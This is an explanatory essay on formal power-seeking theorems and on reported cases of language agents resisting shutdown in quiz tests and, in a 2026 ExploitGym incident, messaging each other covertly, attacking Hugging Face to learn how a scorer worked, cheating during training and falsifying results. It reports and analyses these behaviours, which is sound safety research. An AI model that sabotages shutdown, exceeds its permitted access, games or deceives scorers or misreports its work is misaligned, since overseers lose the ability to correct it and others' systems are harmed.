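Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it settle in any of three rooms. Each of the four outcomes gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. A planner that reads the rewards and picks the best outcome therefore shuts down in 1/4 of the draws and continues in 3/4. It continues more often because three of the four outcomes require it, even though the planner places no value on staying on for its own sake.

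Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this. They work with Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted total. They define the power of a state $s$ as

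$$\mathrm{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total that an optimal policy earns from $s$ when the rewards are $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Power is therefore the ability to do well on many different goals. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. The point where the agent can still choose between the three rooms has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does.

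Real reward functions aren't drawn from a known distribution, so Turner and colleagues state their theorems without assuming one. They take any reward function and consider its orbit, which is the set of functions that assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. An action "tends" to be optimal if, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many functions as the alternative is.

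The proof works by swapping rewards between two regions. Suppose the agent can go left into a region with few options, or right into a region that contains a copy of the left one and something extra. If a reward function makes left better, exchanging the rewards of the left region with those of its copy makes right better. This exchange never turns two different functions into the same one, so every function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Functions that favour left therefore can't be in the majority.

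Another result covers agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time. If such an agent could stay forever in any of several states, it tends not to end up in any particular one. It could still pass through a state that it can leave, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to avoid the nearest ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

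These theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues also show that the action leading to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. When they say "most", they also count every arrangement of rewards equally, although designers choose rewards with care. They acknowledge this, but think it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

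### Agents that do not optimize

No trained agent plays perfectly, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimal choice with any rule that depends on a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function. Let $A$ contain only shutdown and let $B$ contain the three rooms. Write $f(A \mid \theta)$ for the probability that the rule picks an outcome in $A$. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, for every $\theta$ that makes $A$ more likely, there are $n$ rearrangements that make $B$ more likely instead. The rearranged parameters must be allowed ones, and different rearrangements must never lead to the same parameter. Under these conditions, every orbit satisfies

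$$\big|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\big| \;\ge\; n\, \big|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') < f(A \mid \theta')\}\big|$$

We can check this by hand in the example. Rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, six of which give shutdown the 10. In each of those six, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the three rooms produces an assignment where continuing is best. These swaps never produce the same assignment twice, so at least $6 \times 3 = 18$ assignments favour continuing, which is all the rest. The general proof counts in the same way.

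Turner and Tadepalli show that many rules meet the condition, including some that hardly optimize. The table shows several of their rules applied to the 24 arrangements.

| Rule | Shutdown more likely | Equally likely | Continuing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest reward | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Pick the lowest reward | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Pick at random among rewards of 4 or more | 0 | 12 | 12 |
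| Pick at random among all outcomes | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Always shut down | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth rule picks at random and ignores the reward, so nobody could aim it at anything. It still counts as trivially retargetable because no reward makes it favour shutdown. An agent that always continues would count for the same reason. "Retargetable" here means only that the rule can move away from shutdown, which is much weaker than being able to aim a system at a chosen outcome. In the table, only the rule that always shuts down fails the condition.

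For learned behaviour, the condition depends on what training can discover. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, the early Atari-playing algorithm, couldn't train a policy that left the first room, whatever reward each item carried. A hypothetical better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If a key is worth more than a sword, its policy may take the key in the first room and stay there. If the two rewards are swapped, training produces a policy that leaves.

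Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In 2022, they thought trained agents weren't yet dangerous because the agents couldn't learn the long series of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. That is less reassuring now that language agents have resisted shutdown in tests.

### Changing the reward after training

In the example of the agent with one way to shut down and three rooms, engineers could train a separate policy for each random draw of the rewards until it makes the best choice, then freeze it. Three quarters of these cached policies would continue rather than shut down, just as the planner does in three quarters of the draws. If the engineers then drew new rewards without retraining, the planner would choose again based on the new rewards, while each cached policy would repeat its old choice.

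| Before and after the new draw | Planner | Cached policies |
|---|---|---|
| Continues both times | 9/16 | 3/4 |
| Continues, then shuts down | 3/16 | 0 |
| Shuts down, then continues | 3/16 | 0 |
| Shuts down both times | 1/16 | 1/4 |

After the rewards are redrawn, planners and cached policies both still continue 3/4 of the time, so they differ in the rewards they collect but not in how often they stay on. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, a planner earns 4/5 on average, the expected highest of four draws. A cached policy earns 1/2 on average, because the outcome it learned to pick is now no better than any other. A policy can therefore be as insensitive to value as the overtrained rat and still avoid shutdown as often as a planner does.

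An insensitive policy keeps the response it learned in training, so it is a risk if it learned to continue and a safeguard if it learned to shut down. Suppose the operators discover that all three rooms are harmful and make shutdown worth more than any of them. Every planner that receives the new rewards shuts down, but three quarters of the cached policies continue. If the operators instead made one of the rooms worth more than shutdown, every planner would continue, but the quarter of cached policies that had learned to shut down would still do so.

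A frozen network that receives the rewards as input, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, could respond to the new draw much as the planner does.

### Retargeting an agent or retargeting its training

In the example, "retargetable" could describe either the running agent or its training. Someone can aim the planner at a new outcome while it is running by giving it new rewards. The cached policies have no reward setting to change, so only their training is retargetable, in that a different reward would have produced a different policy.

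The theorem about optimal policies doesn't require retargeting at run time. It relates each reward function to the policies that are best for it, whether an agent works out the best action on the spot or a programmer works it out beforehand and stores it in a table. Turner and Tadepalli say explicitly that, in their own theorem, retargetability is a property of the training process and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Neither theorem requires an agent that would pass a devaluation test, because both describe policies across many possible rewards, not how one finished policy would react if its reward changed.

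The theorems do require training to have settled the decision in question. In the example, every policy was trained until it chose correctly between shutting down and continuing. A real system may not get a chance to prevent a shutdown until after training, so its behaviour then depends on how its training generalizes. In his dissertation, Turner (2022) concluded from the theorems that an agent would "very probably" resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. But that same year he also argued that a network trained with a reward won't necessarily pursue that reward in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this caution to the power-seeking theorems generally, and leaves open whether today's most capable systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

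### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close this gap. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, the platform game whose agents learned to run right, this set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

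Now put the agent in a new state, from which it can either shut down or go to other states that it never visited in training. The rewards of those states made no difference to its training, so one can rearrange them freely and every result will still be a training-compatible goal. The proof then exchanges the reward for shutdown, $r_{\text{off}}$, with the reward $r_{\text{room}}$ of some state that the agent can keep returning to. Shutdown pays only once, whereas the agent can collect the other reward on every visit. Its expected number of visits, with later ones discounted, is

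$$N = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = \text{room})\right]$$

If $N$ is greater than 1 and shutting down is optimal, then $r_{\text{off}} \geq N r_{\text{room}}$, so shutdown has the higher reward. After the exchange, the agent can earn $N r_{\text{off}}$ by going to the room and only $r_{\text{room}}$ by shutting down, so shutting down is no longer optimal. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three rooms, that is again 3/4.

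The discount factor determines which states count. Suppose the agent needs 30 steps to reach a room and then stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $N = 0.9^{29}/0.1 \approx 0.47$, so the room doesn't count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $N$ is about 75. If an agent gives more weight to the future, more of its possible goals therefore favour staying on.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
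- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The theorem depends most on the assumption that the agent learns a goal. The agent was never trained on what to do in the new state, so in the proof its learned goal determines its choice there. A cached policy will also produce an action in any state, but that action need not serve any goal in the set. An agent that has only learned to press right will press right, whether or not shutdown lies in that direction. The theorem therefore requires robust pursuit, or goal-directedness in the alignment sense, but it doesn't require an agent that changes course when an outcome loses its value. An agent whose goal nobody could change would also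 meet the assumption, and would be harder to correct.

Some evidence suggests that training doesn't choose goals at random. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent's preferences among new objects followed fairly predictably from its training history. So $n/(n+1)$ is a share of possible goals, not the probability that a particular agent will resist shutdown. The evidence doesn't show that real agents would favour shutdown.

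The ban on negative rewards also matters. If shutdown gives zero reward and every other state gives a negative one, the best policy is to shut down at once. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, discuss an earlier proposal for such an agent. They consider it fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut itself down before doing any work.

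### Agents that keep shutting down in new settings

Gunter and colleagues start from an agent that shuts down in tests, and prove conditions under which it will also shut down in a similar setting. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. Their results cover two kinds of agent.

One result applies to agents that are close to optimal for a known reward. It uses a bisimulation metric, which measures how closely two settings match in their rewards and in where actions lead. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal shuts down in fewer than 20 steps on average during testing. Then, in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within half that margin will shut down in fewer than 21 steps, provided it doesn't "play dead".

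Playing dead means going to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that the agent can leave, such as a standby mode it can wake itself from. Adding such a state may change the setting by an arbitrarily small amount and still produce a policy that never shuts down. A test that checks only whether an agent looks switched off could miss this. The result also requires someone to know the reward for which the policy is nearly optimal, so it gives no protection if the agent has learned a different goal from the one its designers assume.

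The second kind of agent is a fixed policy, such as a language model with frozen weights. The states are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text the model has received, together with any other information about the situation. The actions are the tokens the model can write. Because a small change in the input can change the output probabilities only by a limited amount, Gunter and colleagues can bound how quickly the probability of not shutting down rises as the inputs become less like those in testing. They don't need a reward function or any assumption about goals to derive this bound.

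This is the mathematical counterpart of the cached policy that shuts down after the new draw. Its safety comes from the smoothness of the network's responses, whatever the reward is. But smoothness would presumably also make a fixed policy that resists shutdown in one setting tend to resist it in similar settings.

These results are consistent with the theorem about training-compatible goals because the two papers make different assumptions. Krakovna worked on both. The earlier paper assumes that the new situation has no states in common with training, while the later one concerns small changes. Which one describes a real deployment depends on how much the deployment differs from the tests. The later paper also defines safety fairly leniently. As Gunter and colleagues point out, an agent could resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, and still count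 as safe because it shut down in the end.

### Does counting goals predict anything?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems don't support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realization: certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
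- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI is an existential threat has to show that many artificial agents would want power and also lack any concern strong enough to hold them back.

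His first objection to Turner and colleagues is that they prove a result about avoiding shutdown, not about disempowering humanity. An agent that already wants to disempower humanity would have a reason to avoid shutdown, but an agent can want to avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. Power in their sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales. They conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but don't prove it.

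This objection seems right about the catastrophic claim. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower others. But the narrower result would still matter to anyone who relies on an off switch. Gunter and colleagues argue that a system that seeks power in other ways but doesn't resist shutdown could probably do only limited damage, since people would turn it off once they noticed. If so, resistance to shutdown removes a protection against many faults, including those unrelated to world domination.

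Thorstad's second objection is that the threat would be too easy to fix. One could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's count, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. If nine dream states replaced shutdown in the example, continuing would lead to only three of the 12 outcomes, so the planner would continue in only 1/4 of the draws.

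Few people would trust this as a safety measure. A sensible agent would presumably see the nine dream states as much the same and value them alike. If they share a single reward, the chance of continuing goes back up to 3/4. Thorstad argues that counting states is therefore not a good guide to behaviour, because the result depends on how someone chose to divide up the world.

One reply is to count the features that an agent could care about, rather than states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they permute the values of keys and swords rather than the values of the thousands of possible screens. Nine ways of counting sheep would then be treated as one. This answers the Dreamland case, but it requires a claim about which features training makes an agent care about, and that claim can't be derived from the mathematics. Thorstad thinks that arguments for power-seeking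 need more substantive assumptions of this kind, so the reply partly concedes his point.

His third objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. He would commit a crime in 3/4 of the rearrangements of these values, and the argument that the planner continues relies on the same kind of count. But this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out harmless, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. Similarly, a capable AI system that learns from reasonably good data could reliably come to prefer shutting down to harming people.

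The theorem for trained agents partly avoids this objection, because it permutes only the values that training left undetermined. Most people are brought up not to rob, but an AI system's training may not have covered anything like its first real opportunity to prevent a shutdown. Thorstad could answer that a good learner extends what it has learned to new situations rather than valuing each one separately. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle how the learner will extend what it has learned, and the CoinRun agent extended its training by running past the coin.

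Thorstad thinks such failures mostly affect simple systems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people value, so designers needn't express every goal as a crude formula. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, since one of Liu and colleagues' trained agents restated its new task correctly but still put the phone in the wrong place.

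### Agents built from rigid parts

Thorstad mentions another challenge but doesn't pursue it. Most arguments that infer an agent's likely behaviour from which means would be useful to it assume that the agent has goals and optimizes for them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this assumption in his report *Scheming AIs*, which is about whether an AI system might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later.

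Carlsmith contrasts "clean" with "messy" goal-directedness. A clean agent has something like a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. A messy agent runs on a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb that each respond to particular situations, and its goals are hard to tell apart from its skills. Its parts tend to be "sphex-ish", which he uses to describe behaviour that stops serving its apparent goal when conditions change a little. The word comes from a wasp famous for repeating a fixed routine.

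He expects AI systems of roughly human ability to remain somewhat messy. Explicit reasoning works well across varied tasks, but quick rules of thumb work well when the range of tasks is narrow. A bond trader with well-trained instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in trading cryptocurrency.

Messy agents can still seek power, and Carlsmith cites people as evidence. Much of human life runs on something close to autopilot, yet people pursue money and influence, sometimes ruthlessly. He adds in a footnote that autopilot can itself encode a flexible policy, which the chess networks that play without search also suggest. An agent with separate habits, such as saving money, backing up its files and putting off interruptions, might preserve means useful for many goals, much like the driver who fills the tank every Sunday.

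The human example shows that an agent with many rigid parts can seek power. But people can also reason their way through tasks they have never done before, an ability Carlsmith expects capable AI systems to share. The example therefore doesn't show that an agent with only rigid parts would keep seeking power when someone put a new obstacle in its way.

Scheming in particular seems to require more than habits. A schemer behaves well only because good behaviour will bring it power later, so it has to abandon that behaviour when a real opportunity arrives. Its good behaviour must therefore depend on a calculation about consequences, which psychologists would call goal-directed. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to many situations in order to win, but Carlsmith thinks it would have to be substantially more goal-directed to scheme.

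Messiness also makes agents harder to retarget. If an agent's goals and skills are separate, training can change the goal and the agent will apply all its skill to the new one, but this may not work if they are mixed. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who take a job on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who hates it but wants to donate the wages to animal charities. The second will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. The counting arguments assume that an agent could serve the rearranged rewards about as well as the original ones. This assumption is most doubtful when developers retrain an existing agent instead of training a new one from scratch.

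Carlsmith doesn't claim that real systems have the kind of goals these arguments need. Someone could accept that a model reliably earns high reward in training and still decline to predict what it will do elsewhere. Carlsmith considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways for thinking about alignment to be substantially misguided, especially for capable networks whose inner workings nobody understands.

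## Language agents that resisted shutdown or left their test environment

Some language agents have interfered with attempts to switch them off, and others have broken into computers they had no permission to use. Both look like power-seeking, but the power-seeking theorems only concern how many possible goals favor seeking power, so they can't explain why a particular agent acted as it did. The agent may have calculated that its task required the behavior, in which case it should stop once the task no longer requires it. Alternatively, training may have made persistence something like a habit.

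### Shutdown in the middle of a quiz

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a program that shut the computer down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

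OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown program, sometimes even when instructed in advance to comply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the program, but the models differed a great deal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

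In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team then looked for the cause of the shutdown resistance. In its version of the test, the model had to collect all the problems before it could submit any answers. The shutdown warning came with the third problem, so a model that allowed the shutdown would lose its chance to submit. The team ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

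| What the model was dealing with | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after it submits its answers | 100% |

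These figures use a stricter standard than Palisade's, because any action other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure. The 93% failure rate in the first version includes fairly harmless actions, such as trying to submit the answers early. Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether as a way of accepting the shutdown, so the clearer instruction also told it to keep requesting problems.

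With each of the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of their episodes. These results don't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 episodes is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%.

### What the changed instructions test

Changing the instructions helps distinguish the possible causes of resistance. A model that values its own survival would still have a reason to resist after being told that shutdown comes first, and the threat of replacement should make it resist harder. If it resists only to finish the quiz, the instruction removes its reason, because the user now wants it to allow shutdown more than to finish. A model with a rigid habit of finishing tasks would keep resisting despite the new instruction, much as some of Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned agents repeated an action that only their old task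 called for.

The results are evidence against both a strong survival drive and a rigid habit, at least for these three models in this setting. Google DeepMind concludes that the models resisted because their instructions were ambiguous. That explains the first version better than the second, which told the model it must comply. Gemini still failed in 16% of episodes with the second version, possibly because it doubted that the message was real. In 89% of those failures, its written reasoning considered whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle. It failed without expressing this doubt in only about 18 of every 1,000 episodes.

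One commenter on the post prefers a different explanation, that the models recognized that staying on would help them finish but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Another replied that this is only narrow instrumental reasoning, tied to one task, and not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. In both accounts, the model resists shutdown to complete its task. The commenters differ more about the future. The first expects longer training on long tasks to strengthen such reasoning, and doubts that developers can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

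The results don't show that a model calculated anything, because a cached policy that had learned to follow whichever instruction is labeled as the highest priority would also comply. Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A model that weighed the authority of its instructions would presumably be more likely to obey the system prompt, so obedience may partly depend on where the instruction appears.

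The version where shutdown comes last is closer to outcome devaluation, because shutdown no longer prevents the model from getting anything it was working for. But full compliance in that version is also consistent with resistance being a habit triggered by unfinished problems, since none are left by then. Google DeepMind did not try a better test, which would leave the problems unfinished but make them worthless, for instance by telling the model that the quiz is cancelled and nobody will read its answers.

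| | A habit of finishing tasks predicts | Weighing outcomes predicts | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means never rewarded in training | Only moves that training reinforced | New moves that help finish the quiz | Some sabotaged the shutdown program, but training may have rewarded similar moves |
| Obstacles | The same moves again | Another way to hand in the answers | They tried several, including submitting early and saving their work |
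| Reason for resisting removed | Resistance continues while problems remain | Resistance stops | Resistance stopped in Google DeepMind's tests |

The evidence on the last prediction is the strongest, but it depends on how the instructions are worded. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's firmest instruction, that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's instructions in its own setting and confirmed that they worked less well than the instructions DeepMind had used.

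Independent replications are still small. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a one-week attempt, and its author leans towards mundane explanations. It doesn't settle whether higher stakes or more pressure to finish could make models resist again even when the instructions are clear. If so, the clear instructions would have outweighed the reason to resist without removing it, as the first commenter thinks.

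*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim but are weak evidence for the second, because the models that Google DeepMind tested stopped resisting once someone clearly stated which instruction took priority.

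### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers got into parts of its internal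 systems. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Impossible tasks seem to have set this off. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A task from this group was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

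$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the flags alone would have earned a perfect score. The agents spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how scoring worked.

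Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
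| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for around 60% of them was to understand the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two motives were often hard to tell apart, and in both cases the attack was a means of getting a passing score.

### A plan to pass or a habit of persisting?

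The strongest evidence that the agents weighed outcomes is that they kept working after they could produce the flags. A habit of submitting any available answer would have led them to submit the flags and stop. They continued because they expected the flags to fail, so a false belief about the result seems to have controlled what they did.

Some agents also explicitly compared risks and benefits. One had prepared a mechanism to interfere with the scoring of its own submission. It estimated that the mechanism would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its chances in more than 20%, so it removed the mechanism minutes before submitting.

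Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs but would give the rest useful information. One with a very large remaining budget reasoned that its chance of passing was already poor: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is hard to reconcile with a drive to stay switched on. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes peer-preservation, in which models protect other models from shutdown, whereas these agents sometimes pressed each other to give up their runs.

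But training had also rewarded conduct of this kind. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and later found that training had also reinforced cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to change the time shown on a post, on a page that offered no way to do it. It took control of more of its computer than it was supposed to and also earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during training. Since May, agents had also been leaving each other improvised messages during training.

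The agents therefore used familiar kinds of methods, although the particular intrusions were new. Some intrusions exploited previously unreported flaws, so the agents can't simply have repeated stored responses. Training may have cached a general tendency to look for a way around whenever a task is blocked, while the agents worked out each step as they went. That would reverse Dezfouli and colleagues' account of rats, in which a rat chooses a sequence of actions for its outcome and then carries it out automatically.

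The agents' instructions said to use only the intended flaw and warned that other methods would fail, so unclear instructions don't explain this case. Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One continued anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents seem to have treated the rule mainly as a fact about how they would be scored. A few held back on ethical grounds, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, which bears on Thorstad's question of whether AI systems would have scruples strong enough to restrain them.

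Instructions can still have a large effect. In preliminary tests after the incident, the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. Because the tests changed both at once, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

| | A habit of persisting predicts | Weighing outcomes predicts | What the agents did |
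|---|---|---|---|
| Means never rewarded in training | Variations on moves that earned reward | New means whenever they might help | They found new intrusions, but of a kind that training had rewarded |
| Obstacles | More of the same moves | A new plan to suit the obstacle | They changed plans and divided up the work |
| Reason for the attack removed | The attack continues | The attack stops | Unclear |

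Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer. One leading agent seemed to lose interest when others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, and many other agents stopped running at the same time, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. The fall in activity is therefore weak evidence of what the agents would have done if their runs had continued. A more informative test would have been to tell them that nobody would check how they obtained their flags and see whether they abandoned the attack.

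### How far to trust the written reasoning

Much of this evidence consists of what the agents wrote before acting. The reasons they gave may have had little influence on their actions, as with the agent that restated its new task correctly and then put the phone in the wrong place. Readers can also misunderstand those reasons. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have been deceptive without being caught. The researchers did not have time to check the labels for the agents' motives carefully.

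The record of actions also has gaps. Agents falsified results in at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases the researchers found were small tests, but the researchers might have missed more skilful falsification.

The reasoning is nonetheless more credible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search found no sign that they had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. They apparently assumed that the scorer would not read it. OpenAI also tries not to train on written reasoning, which should give models less incentive to make it look good. This evidence suggests that the agents were candid, but it doesn't show that their stated reasons caused their actions.

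A model's reasoning deserves most weight when it explains an action that would otherwise make little sense, such as continuing to study the scorer after it already had the flags. An experiment provides better evidence, as when Google DeepMind used Gemini's reasoning to form a hypothesis about why it resisted shutdown, then tested the hypothesis by changing the instructions. A similar experiment would be hard to run on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has shut it down and restricted access to it.

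### The three questions for the resisting and escaping agents

The models that resisted shutdown stopped resisting when a clear instruction gave shutdown priority or when they had already submitted their answers. Their resistance was therefore sensitive to the task, but no one tested whether they would still resist if the quiz became worthless before they finished it. It is also unknown whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have stopped if the attack had lost its purpose.

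The attacking agents adapted very well to changed conditions. When one route failed, they looked for others, and hundreds switched to Hugging Face within hours of the first successful intrusion. A few told the others when a login stopped working so that nobody would waste time on it. The models in the quiz also tried several ways to save their answers, though they faced far fewer obstacles.

Staying switched on serves many outcomes, but the quiz models seem to have pursued it only for the quiz. The attacking agents went much further, gaining internet access, login details and control over other computers, all of which serve many outcomes. Of the 100 agents whose motives the researchers examined, 66 showed interest in shared infrastructure or login details. Some said that general capabilities would help other agents with different tasks. Some gave up their own runs even as the agents were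 acquiring these means.
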